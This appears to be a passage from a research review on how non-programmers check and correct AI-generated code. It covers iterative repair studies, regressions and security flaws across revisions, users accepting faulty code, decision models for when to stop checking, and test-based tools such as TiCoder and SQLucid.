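Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the programmers' 80. GPT-4 never expressed doubt about its explanations, while the programmers did in seven cases. The repair rates are lower than in IntelliExplain partly because they include cases where the feedback was inaccurate and partly because many of the problems were harder. On competition problems, GPT-4 failed about six times out of seven even with a programmer's help.

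Olausson and colleagues also found that starting again can be better than continuing to repair. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and tried to repair each one once, it solved 5% more problems than when it wrote 20 programs and repaired none. When it wrote two programs and tried to repair each ten times, it solved 3% fewer than when it wrote 22. A program based on the wrong idea may not be worth repairing. But the researchers could pick out the one correct program among 20 by using tests, which a non-expert usually doesn't have.

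In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models up to ten attempts at each of 32 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They used the problems that the models had failed most often. After each attempt, the model received an error message or a failed test, along with all its previous attempts.

Of the four models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Both kept improving over successive rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped improving after one or two rounds. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the problems on its first attempt, but in a trial run it solved 68.8% of them within ten attempts.

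Some of that gain would probably have happened without feedback. Zhang and Kothari chose the problems because first attempts had failed, so a second attempt had a fair chance of doing better by luck. Unlike Olausson and colleagues, they did not compare the loop with ten fresh attempts. All four models also date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

The type of error mattered as much as the number of rounds. When Java code would not compile, the next attempt fixed the problem in 15 of 17 cases. When the code ran but gave a wrong answer, the next attempt was better 34% of the time. The reasoning models improved on a little over half of their wrong answers, and the other models on just over a quarter. A non-expert has to deal with the wrong answers, because an agent can find and fix a crash by itself.

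Even these rates overstate how often errors were fixed, because Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests than the last. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 produced ten programs in a row that were too slow. The fifth passed 99.85% of the tests and the other nine passed 99.56%. The fifth attempt counted as a fix, although the program still failed and the sixth attempt lost the gain. A revision can also pass more tests overall while failing some that the old version passed. Zhang and Kothari acknowledge that their figures don't capture these regressions.

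### When requirements arrive one at a time

So far the user has wanted the same thing throughout and has only corrected the model. Many people instead start with a rough request and add details as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this lowers models' performance. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a language model simulating the user revealed at most one piece per message. The six types of task included writing Python functions and SQL queries.

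In one study, 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Scores fell even in two-message conversations. The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions and write a complete solution too early, then rely on that solution when later messages contradicted it. When the instruction arrived in pieces, a model's best attempts were only slightly worse, but its results varied much more between conversations.

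Real conversations could go worse than the simulated ones, because the simulated user always supplied every necessary detail eventually and stayed on topic. The simulation also stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the model had no chance to spoil it later. In the 2021 experiment, the model rarely managed to go back to an earlier version when people asked it to, and this became more of a problem as the conversation grew longer.

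In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that performance falls but argue that the cause is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not a lack of capability. Their method for closing this gap reduced the decline in a range of models. If they are right, more capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. Under either explanation, restating all the requirements in one message should help, because the model then has less to piece together.

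IntelliExplain's users were less exposed to this decline because they began with a complete question. People who vibe code an application can hardly avoid it, since they often discover what they want by trying the latest version.

### Rules that disappear and features that break

Vir and colleagues examined what happens to an application as requests accumulate. Before designing their FlowCheck tool, they had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial application builder Lovable each build the same four applications: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery.

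Each application went through four stages with the same scripted prompts. The system built a first version, added a feature, reorganised the application and then changed a feature. The researchers had written down what they expected beforehand, and they checked the result by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system. They sorted the failures into five kinds:

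| Kind of failure | Example | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the wrong data | Clicking a small picture in the gallery opened a different image | All three systems |
| An earlier rule disappears | Tasks could go straight from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier prompt had ruled out | All three systems |
| A visible feature does nothing | Dropping a card on the archive area did not archive it | Claude and DeepSeek |
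| A change breaks a working feature | Cards no longer showed their status after the task board became a whiteboard | All three systems |
| The application saves data wrongly | Saved favourites pointed to different images after the page reloaded | All three systems |

The scheduler shows how easily a rule can disappear. At first, each speaker could occupy only one time slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers in the same slot, which did not affect that rule because speakers can share a slot while each still appears only once. But all three systems dropped the old rule when they added the new one, perhaps because the two sound so similar.

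Vir and colleagues don't give the number of failures of each kind, so we can't tell how many came from later changes and how many were there from the start. The prompts were also scripted, so no user could report problems between stages. A real user would probably have noticed that the cards had lost their status and asked for it back. The missing rule about speakers is harder to notice, because nothing looks wrong until someone schedules the same person twice.

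Other tests of repeated changes have had similar results. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), coding agents had to extend their own programs over a series of checkpoints, and no combination of model and tool passed every checkpoint of any problem. Their code was also 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 Python projects, which leaves an agent with more to read and more it could break in the next revision. By October 2026, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) was testing 12 frontier models on whether each revision still met earlier requirements.

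*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found very few regressions when an agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. At most 2.9% of rounds made things worse. This is reassuring about repairs, but each task had one fixed goal and the loop stopped once the code passed, so the agent never had to add a feature to a finished program. The total may also include rounds that never ran because the task was already solved. If so, the risk in each actual revision was higher. Together with Vir and colleagues' results, this suggests that new requests are riskier than further attempts at an old one, although nobody has compared the two directly.

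Security errors can build up without changing anything the user sees. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short C and Java programs that experts and automatic tools had judged secure. They asked GPT-4o to revise each program ten times in a row, using four kinds of request. Nobody corrected the code between rounds.

The first revisions contained an average of 2.1 security flaws per program, and the last three rounds averaged 6.2. Requests for new features led to the most flaws:

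| Request | Flaws found over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Add a feature | 158 |
| Make the code faster or use less memory | 124 |
| "Please improve this code to make it better" | 67 |
| Improve security | 38 |

In one case, the program checked whether a user was logged in. Over successive rounds, GPT-4o added storage that exposed the database to attack and a password-recovery feature that could leak information. Each addition would have looked like progress to someone who was only using the program.

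GPT-4o is an old model, and ten rounds without review is an extreme case, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge. Longer programs have more places for flaws, so some of the increase may come from added code rather than from repeated revision itself. But users of vibe-coded applications also ask for one feature after another, and non-experts can't review the code between requests.

### Checking more than the last change

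A project can collect errors even when almost every revision succeeds. If 2.9% of rounds broke something, and the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one regression in 20 rounds would be about 44%. This is only an illustration, because the true rate for non-experts' applications is unknown and some regressions are obvious enough for users to report.

If the code is a single query, the user can guard against this by rereading the whole explanation after each round. With an application, users naturally try the feature they just asked for, and any summary from the agent will probably describe its latest edits.

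In the scheduler, a user who had asked for several speakers per slot would put two people in the same slot and see that it worked. They would discover the missing rule only by putting one person in two slots, which they had no reason to try.

Users could keep a list of rules and test every one after each change. If each round added one rule, the 20th round would require 20 checks, and all 20 rounds together would require 210. Few people would do that by hand, which is one reason Vir and colleagues built a tool to check such rules automatically.

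## When users stop, and what finding no errors proves

A user who finds no errors in the explanation ends the loop and keeps the code. How strongly this shows that the code is correct depends on how many wrong programs also pass this check. The rates that Yan and colleagues published for each step of the loop allow a rough first estimate.

### Where attempts fail

When the first answer is wrong, the user has to comment on it, the comment has to be accurate, and the model has to repair the code. Multiplying the rates for these three steps should roughly give the success rate. Yan and colleagues did not do this calculation themselves, but their figures allow it:

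| | SQL, chat | Python, chat | SQL, loop | Python, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with corrective feedback | 51.53% | 65.64% | 56.73% | 96.67% |
| Feedback that was accurate | 38.46% | 42.22% | 52.83% | 63.86% |
| Accurate instructions that led to correct code | 60.00% | 94.44% | 80.95% | 88.64% |
| Product of the three | 12% | 26% | 24% | 55% |
| Measured success rate | 10.33% | 26.44% | 21.86% | 51.75% |

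The fit is close but only indicative, because the rates don't all cover the same cases. In plain chat, for example, the first row includes people who pasted the code back or quoted a failed test, while the second row leaves them out. The third row covers only instructions. Including rephrased questions and step-by-step recipes lowers the loop's products to 22% and 51%, almost exactly the measured rates. The fit also isn't independent evidence, since all the rates describe the same conversations.

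The calculation is more useful for showing where attempts fail. Even if the model had acted correctly on every accurate comment, the SQL success rate in the loop would have reached only about 30%. If users had instead commented on every task with the same accuracy, it would have reached about 40%. The 40% estimate is optimistic, because the errors nobody mentioned were probably harder to see. In Python, most failures came from inaccurate comments.

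### Accepting wrong code

Every first answer in the experiment was wrong, but users gave no corrective feedback in 43% of SQL conversations in the loop, so they left an error unchallenged each time. The figure was only 3% in Python, where failed tests alerted users, though the tasks also differed in other ways and participants knew more Python than SQL.

Some of the 43% may have given up instead of accepting the code. Besides "Complete", the interface had a button for skipping a task when the model seemed unable to solve it after several attempts. Yan and colleagues don't report how often people pressed each one. Someone who had never commented on the code had little reason to skip the task, so most of these conversations probably ended in premature acceptance. The five-minute limit probably explains few of them, because participants averaged only 90 seconds per SQL task.

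In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance more directly. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small functions with a coding agent. Two of the functions were correct, two had a defect that made the study's automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied with the code, so submitting faulty code meant accepting it.

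They handed in faulty code in 43 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

One task was to add up a club member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The 71 tasks ended as follows:

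| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had therefore checked the code in some way, but without looking for anything specific. A non-expert who reads an explanation and thinks "that sounds right" is checking in much the same way.

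The participants could read code, so they were more skilled than most of the users discussed here. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, compared with 57.1% for the seven advanced programmers. The overall rate also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

### The limit on re-reading

A cautious user might read the explanation again before accepting the code. To see how much this helps, suppose the explanation reveals a share *d* of errors, and a reader notices a revealed error with probability *s* each time they look. An error can escape in two ways. Either the explanation hides it, which happens with probability 1 − *d*, or the explanation reveals it and the reader misses it every time. If the looks are independent, the chance of missing the error after *k* looks is:

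(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *s*)^*k*

The table uses *s* = 0.7 and two values of *d*. The first is roughly the share of errors that IntelliExplain's explanations revealed for SQL, and the second is close to the share for GPT-5.2 on short programs.

| Looks | Chance of missing an error, *d* = 0.5 | Chance of missing an error, *d* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 41% |
| 2 | 55% | 23% |
| 3 | 51% | 17% |
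| No limit | 50% | 15% |

With the weaker explanation, looking three times instead of once lowers the chance by only 14 points. Even a perfect reader can't bring it below 50%, no matter how often they look, because some errors don't show up in the explanation. An ordinary reader with the better explanation already does better. With the weaker one, getting below 50% takes other evidence, such as a test with a known answer.

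The assumed value of 0.7 is plausible. Users of the loop gave accurate feedback in about 30% of SQL conversations, and about half of the explanations revealed the error. If all the accurate feedback came from explanations that revealed the error, users gave accurate feedback on about 60% of the errors they could have seen. They may have noticed a few more but described them badly.

The assumption that repeated readings are independent is harder to defend. A reader who misses an error through distraction may well catch it on the second look, but one who doesn't know that 1 is not a prime number will miss the same error every time. In the extreme case, 70% of readers always see a revealed error and 30% never do, so the chance of missing an error stays at 65% however often they read the explanation.

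Asking other people helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more, because students were more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

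A user who asks friends to read an explanation could avoid this problem by acting on any objection instead of taking a vote. Adding readers could then only reduce the number of missed errors, but it would also lead to objections to more correct programs. If each reader independently objects to 10% of correct programs, at least one of three readers will object to about 27% of them.

### How likely accepted code is to be wrong

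The chance that a user misses an error is different from the chance that accepted code is wrong, which also depends on how often the model makes errors. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose users catch half of all wrong programs and wrongly reject 10% of correct ones. For 1,000 programs, the numbers are:

| | 30% of code is wrong | 5% of code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 300 | 50 |
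| Wrong programs accepted | 150 | 25 |
| Correct programs accepted | 630 | 855 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 19% | 3% |

Users are equally careful in both columns, but code in which they find no errors is more likely to be wrong in the first. There, checking lowers the chance of an error from 30% to 19%, so almost one accepted program in five is still wrong. In the second column, accepted code is usually right, mainly because the model usually got it right before users checked it.

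A user rarely knows which column applies, because the error rate depends on the model and the task. A model that is wrong 5% of the time on simple queries may be wrong far more often on an unusual one. The risk of an error also grows with the size of the program. If an application has ten parts, each with the 3% risk in the second column, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 25%, assuming the errors are independent.

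### Whether rarer errors make users less watchful

The calculation assumes that users catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are. Research on visual search suggests they may catch a smaller share when errors are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and in drivers watching for hazards.

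In some of these tasks, as in an explanation loop, the person decides when to stop. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a doctor screening for breast cancer can study each image for as long as they like before moving on. Only three or four women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, so moving on is nearly always right. Stopping would also nearly always be right for a user whose model seldom makes mistakes.

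Researchers disagree about what causes these misses. Epping and colleagues attribute them to systematic biases in how people judge what they see, which would affect every look in the same way. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute them mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, a second look after a break should catch more of the errors.

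None of these experiments involved explanations of code, and comparing the meaning of two sentences is a different task from finding a shape in an image. The nearest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed the defect in only 1 of 11. A single success may have made them relax, but the second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

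Even if users became much less watchful, a better model would still let fewer wrong programs through. If 5% of programs are wrong and users catch only a fifth of them, 40 wrong programs in 1,000 get through. That is more than the 25 in the table, but far fewer than the 150 that get through when 30% are wrong. If users accepted everything, 50 would get through. However, less watchful users would be less likely to catch a rare error that matters, and they might start using the model for more serious work because it had been right so often.

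### Why people stop

In interviews about their everyday use of AI, 12 regular users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been right before. The participants in the coding experiment gave similar reasons. Some also accepted code because it had passed the available checks, and one accepted code they didn't fully understand because its output was what they expected. A laboratory task gives people little reason to care whether the code works, so they may check more carefully when they need it themselves, but they may also have less time to do so.

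Users may stop correcting code when the result looks plausible, just as they may when it passes a check, especially if the result is a whole application with a tidy layout and working buttons.

Anthropic (2026), in *The AI Fluency Index*, found some evidence that people question finished-looking work less. The company analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. About 12% of them produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an interactive tool. The table shows how users' behaviour in these conversations differed from the rest:

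| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
| Refining the work over several messages | +9.7 points |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

People directed the work more and questioned it slightly less. They also refined it over more rounds, so the length of a conversation is a poor guide to how carefully the user has checked the result.

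Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. But it warns that users may have checked the work elsewhere, such as by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, and that appearance may matter more than factual accuracy in some of these tasks. The differences are small and don't establish a cause. The sample also misses the clearest cases of stopping early, people who took the first answer and left, because it included only conversations with several exchanges.

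The vibe coding survey by Fawzy and colleagues covers what people say they do outside the chat. The typical respondent in all three groups (non-developers, novices and professionals) agreed that they usually run the code once to see if it works. The groups differed more on whether they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code. The median response was "agree" among non-developers, neutral among novices and "disagree" among professionals.

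Practice seems to matter more than job title. After Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had been vibe coding and how many hours they spent coding with and without AI, the three groups no longer differed significantly in how often they checked. People who spent more time coding without AI checked more often, but nearly half of the non-developers never coded without it. The survey can't show that practice makes people check more, since careful people may be more likely to write code themselves.

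*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) analysed 101 blog posts, forum threads and other informal sources, and describes people who skip testing, trust the code uncritically or leave the checking to the AI. These accounts show that such habits exist, but people who write about their experiences online are not a representative sample.

Other users carry on when they should stop. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites the case of a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat. The user knew something was wrong, but each message gave the model only the latest symptom. After several rounds without progress, it would probably have been better to give up or start again.

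### When stopping is reasonable

Checking takes time, so a sensible user will sometimes stop before they are sure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the choice of when to stop as a search. In its main example, finding a mistake, if there is one, takes five minutes on average. Repairing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with it later if nobody finds it takes 600. Finding the mistake therefore saves 590 minutes, not counting the time spent searching.

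At any moment, there is some probability that the work contains a mistake the user has not yet found. The next minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding such a mistake. One more minute is worth spending as long as the following holds:

probability of an undiscovered mistake × 1/5 × 590 minutes > 1 minute

This gives a threshold of about 0.85%. The probability that the program is wrong falls as the user checks without finding an error, and they should stop when it reaches the threshold. That takes about 18 minutes if 30% of the model's programs are wrong, and about nine if 5% are. A user who spends less time checking a better model may therefore be acting sensibly, and both users end up with the same 0.85% risk.

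The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a mistake would take only an hour to fix later, the threshold rises to 10%, and someone whose model is wrong 5% of the time is better off not checking at all. Skipping the check would suit a script that renames holiday photos, provided there is a copy of the photos. When the consequences of a mistake fall on other people, a user who counts only their own time will stop checking too early.

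Lijo assumes that a user can find any mistake by looking long enough, but explanations hide some of them. Suppose 30% of programs are wrong and the explanation reveals only half of the errors. If we extend his model to this case, the user should stop after about 14 minutes, earlier than before, because there are fewer errors to find. About 16% of the programs would still be wrong, and nearly all of those would contain errors that the explanation had hidden. It can thus be reasonable to stop reading even though a substantial risk of error remains. Using the code is a separate decision, and for anything important it would often be unreasonable.

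Under the same assumptions about time, the model estimates that a user who believes an AI's mistakes are ten times rarer than they are loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed mistakes. A user who believes they are ten times more common than they are loses about seven minutes. Trusting too much loses more time because missed mistakes take hours to fix, while unnecessary checking takes minutes. These figures apply when mistakes are common enough that both users do some checking.

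A run of good results is weaker evidence than it feels. After ten correct programs in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold would take 352 correct programs in a row. Someone would also have to check each one properly, because a program doesn't count as correct just because the user noticed no errors.

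Lijo is an independent researcher, and his paper contains no new data on people. In its one experiment, an AI reviewer checked the figures in short financial briefs written by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer made a tenth as many mistakes as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may respond differently, but the result fits his model's prediction that checking falls when the checker expects fewer mistakes.

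### Correcting code that was right

Lijo's model also assumes that repairs always work and that checkers never report a mistake that isn't there. But in an explanation loop, a user can misread a correct explanation and ask for a change that introduces an error.

In the Bayes example, this risk becomes serious when few programs are wrong. If 30% of programs are wrong, users object to 150 wrong programs and 70 correct ones, so about a third of their objections are mistaken. If 5% are wrong, they object to 25 wrong programs and 95 correct ones, so nearly four in five objections are mistaken.

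Suppose the model repairs four out of five of the wrong programs that users object to. If 5% of programs are wrong, the loop repairs 20 in every 1,000. Users also object to 95 correct programs, and if the model spoils more than about 21% of those, the loop does more harm than good. If 30% are wrong, the loop repairs 120 programs and helps even if the model spoils all 70 correct ones that users object to. With equally careful users, the loop could therefore be harmful with a strong model even if it is useful with a weak one.

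The 10% rate of mistaken objections is an assumption, and the true rate for non-experts is unknown. IntelliExplain's tasks included only incorrect code, so they can't measure how often users break correct code. In the MISP study, which did include correct queries, answers from real users did not improve the strongest model's results, so users may have broken about as many queries as they fixed.

A user may notice that a revision made the program worse and ask for the old version back, which would limit the damage. But someone who objected because they misunderstood the explanation may be pleased with the change. The new explanation matches their mistaken idea of what the program should do, so they find no more errors and stop.

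## Checks that catch errors users miss

Rereading an explanation can't reveal an error that the explanation leaves out, so a user who wants to be surer needs other evidence. Non-experts often don't know the right answer to check against, but even those who could not write a test may recognise a wrong result in a small example or know what should happen when they press a button. The remedies below differ mainly in how much of this knowledge they require and in what form.

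### Tests the user confirms or rejects

The simplest remedy is for the model to write the test and the user to judge it. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduced TiCoder, which has the user judge tests before it shows any code. In one example, the user wants a function that returns True if a text consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder shows the user a test in which "aa_bb_cc" gives True. The user rejects it because the text has three sequences, and TiCoder discards every program that returns True for that text.

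The system picks its questions by having the model write many candidate programs and many tests, then running every test on every program. It gives each test this score:

score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

Each test divides the candidate programs into those that pass it and those that fail it. A test scores 1 if the split is even and 0 if all the programs agree. The user sees the highest-scoring test first, because either answer will remove a large share of the candidates.

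Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 people who had at least a year of Python experience, most of them more than five years. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five. Each person did one task without tests, one in which they confirmed or rejected two tests, and one in which they supplied the expected outputs themselves.

| | No tests | Confirm or reject | Supply the output |
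|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Confirming tests clearly helped. The gain from supplying outputs was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time.

One task suggests why supplying the output is harder. The function had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, probably because they forgot that the count starts from 0. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a test with the wrong answer 3. In another task both tests had wrong outputs, and everyone asked to confirm them rejected both.

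In this system, a mistaken answer from a user removes every correct program and leaves only wrong ones, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

The 84% doesn't predict how non-experts would do, because participants read and ran the code to choose among the three or four programs that remained after two correct answers. Someone who can't do that would need more tests or would have to trust the system's ranking. A simulation in which the "user" always answered correctly gives an idea of how reliable that ranking is. On MBPP, the Python exercises also used for IntelliExplain, an early version of GPT-4 gave a correct program 67.1% of the time on its own, 81.6% after one confirmed or rejected test, and 83.7% after five. Most of the gain came from the first question, which is encouraging for users who won't answer many.

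### Inputs on which the programs disagree

Non-programmers tried a similar method on SQL in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). The user sees a question, a tiny made-up database and several possible results, and picks the result that answers the question. The system tracks which query produced each result, so the user chooses between queries without seeing any of them.

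One of their examples asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. The first query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and keeps the names that appear in both lists. The second looks for individual students who own both. To see the difference, consider this small table, which adds a third student to their example:

| Student | Pets |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
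| Alice Smith | Cat |
| Ben Lee | Dog and cat |

The first query returns Alice and Ben, and the second returns only Ben. Anyone who understands the question can see that Alice does not have both pets. An explanation might well hide this error, since either query could be restated as "Which students have both a cat and a dog?"

The same approach would work for the query about left-handed tennis winners. If the table contains only one WTA Championships match, and one left-handed player beat another in it, the right answer is 1 but the faulty query returns 0.

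Zhong and colleagues allow for mistakes by lowering the probability of the queries that the user's answer contradicts, without discarding them. Suppose the model gives the first query a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. The system initially assumes that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random, so with two results to choose from they pick the right one 85% of the time. If the user picks "Ben", the chance that the second query is right becomes:

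(0.40 × 0.85) ÷ (0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15) = 79%

If the user also picks the second query's result for another table, the chance rises to 96%. The system stops asking once one query is above 90%, or after three questions.

To find a useful table, the system generates many large random databases, keeps the one whose answer is expected to be most informative, and deletes rows until at most 30 are left. The tables people saw had about eight rows on average. Spider's own sample databases average 33,295 rows, far too many to check by eye.

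Eleven university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science answered questions about 240 requests from Spider. The query that OpenAI's Codex ranked most likely was correct for 59% of the requests, while the query the system chose after the students' answers was correct for 75%. The gain was largest on hard requests, where accuracy rose from 43% to 73%. It was smaller on the hardest requests, where accuracy rose from 36% to 47%.

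Part of that success came from combining the answers of two or three people per request, who each answered about two questions. Individual answers were right only 72% of the time. Someone working alone would give the system fewer answers to combine. On the other hand, these students were interpreting other people's requests. Some lost time on requests such as counting "the number of friends Kyle has" in a database with two Kyles, whereas a person asking their own question would know which Kyle they meant.

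The method is good at exposing details that plain-language explanations tend to skip. When people were shown a tie for the youngest person, they wanted everyone of that age, but the reference query returned only one name. The query for the most frequent booking status also returns only one result when there is a tie, and its restated question doesn't show this. Other tables exposed queries that left out singers with no concerts. When Zhong and colleagues used the tool themselves, they found errors in 61 of the 240 reference queries written by database experts. Studies that score people's work against Spider's references may therefore have rejected some correct queries and accepted some wrong ones.

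The approach also has drawbacks. Some students found the work boring, and some questions required adding numbers such as 170,115 and 50,456. The system has to generate thousands of candidate queries per request.

More fundamentally, both methods can only choose between programs the model has already written. For 12% of the requests, none of the 16 candidates was right. If every candidate counts countries where Spanish is official when the user wanted those where it is predominant, no table will make the candidates give different results. The user could reject all the results if a table happened to expose the mistake, but nothing would lead the system to search for one.

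### Real results beside each step

A system can show what the query does to the user's own data instead of inventing a small example. In *SQLucid*, users click on a step of the explanation to see the result up to that point. For a question about the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu, the first step shows all flights, the second shows only those on that route, and the third shows the lowest price. If the second table contained flights in the opposite direction, the user would see the mistake there, but could not detect it from the final price alone.

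The 30 people in the main study included 15 who had never used SQL. They had ten minutes with each of three tools to work on eight tasks:

| | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Completed tasks that were correct | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Confidence in the queries (1–7) | 3.79 | 5.29 | 6.42 |

People new to SQL solved 5.4 tasks with SQLucid, almost as many as the 5.9 solved by the five experts. But this may not be due to the intermediate results alone, because users could also edit the explanation, as they could in STEPS, the earlier system by Tian and colleagues that SQLucid builds on. The STEPS study used the same number of tasks and the same time limit, and its participants were correct on 86% of the tasks they completed. The comparison is rough because the participants differed, but it gives no sign that intermediate results made people's answers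 more accurate.

A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. Eight people used four versions of the tool, which differed in whether they showed intermediate results and whether they included links that highlight the data mentioned in the explanation.

| Version | Tasks completed | Completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With links to the data | 5.5 | 83.1% |
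| With intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

People worked faster with the extra features and felt significantly more confident, but the share of correct answers rose by less than three percentage points. With eight participants, the study could easily have missed a larger effect on accuracy. If confidence rises faster than accuracy, users may stop while the query is still wrong, because the loop ends when they feel satisfied. One participant said that "intermediate results give me confidence about the final outcome". In the larger study, users rated their confidence at 6.42 out of 7, but about one in seven of their finished queries was wrong.

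Intermediate results expose steps that keep or drop the wrong rows, provided the user can tell which rows are wrong. They are less useful when a table has thousands of plausible rows, or when the mistake only matters for a case the data doesn't contain yet. For example, if the code mishandles ties between booking statuses, its results will look right until a tie occurs. A user can check for this mistake with a made-up table that includes a tie.

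### Questions from the model

A model can also ask what the user meant. Wu (2023) proposed this in *Large Language Models Should Ask Clarifying Questions to Increase Confidence* because good software engineers ask about unclear requirements before they write code. In his design, one copy of a model writes code, and another reads the request and the code, looks for anything doubtful and asks the user about it. The first copy then uses the answers to revise the code.

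His one example is a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, in a sequence where each number is the sum of the two before it. GPT-3.5's first version returned 0 for negative inputs, which the request hadn't mentioned. The second copy generated a question about what should happen in that case. The question is useful because it lets the user decide behavior that the code would otherwise have set without their knowledge.

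But the same prompt produced more than 20 questions about a very short function, including whether it should support "concurrent or parallel execution", which documentation standards it should follow and how it would be versioned. A non-expert could answer few of these, and might reasonably stop reading before reaching one that mattered. Wu did not test the idea with users.

The studies that did test questions with users suggest that it matters what the questions are about. In the *Dango* experiment on data tables, questions about unclear parts of the request saved more time than an editable explanation did. MISP asks only about parts of a query where the underlying model has low confidence, so users get no question about a misreading the model makes with high confidence. In the *SQLucid* study, MISP users skipped 19% of all tasks.

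Questions can also divide a large request into decisions that a non-expert can handle one at a time, a division non-experts find hard to make themselves. SQLucid suggests using the system's step-by-step explanation as a first plan, which the user only has to correct. In its example, a social scientist wants to know which destination was most popular in the first quarter of 2022 and which airport had the most flights there. The system interprets "first quarter" as January and ignores the year. She changes one step to cover January to March and adds another for 2022.

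The first correction is easy because she can see the word "January". For the second, she has to notice that the year is missing, and Virk and Liu's business users often missed such omissions. With a direct question such as "Which months and which year?", she would not have to notice the omission herself, but the system would have to detect that the dates needed checking.

### Highlighting what changed

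Yan and colleagues proposed two ways to help users who overlook small changes from one explanation to the next, but tested neither. One was to highlight the changes, and the other was to show how the user's feedback had affected the code. Highlighting would take users little effort, since they would only have to look at the marked words.

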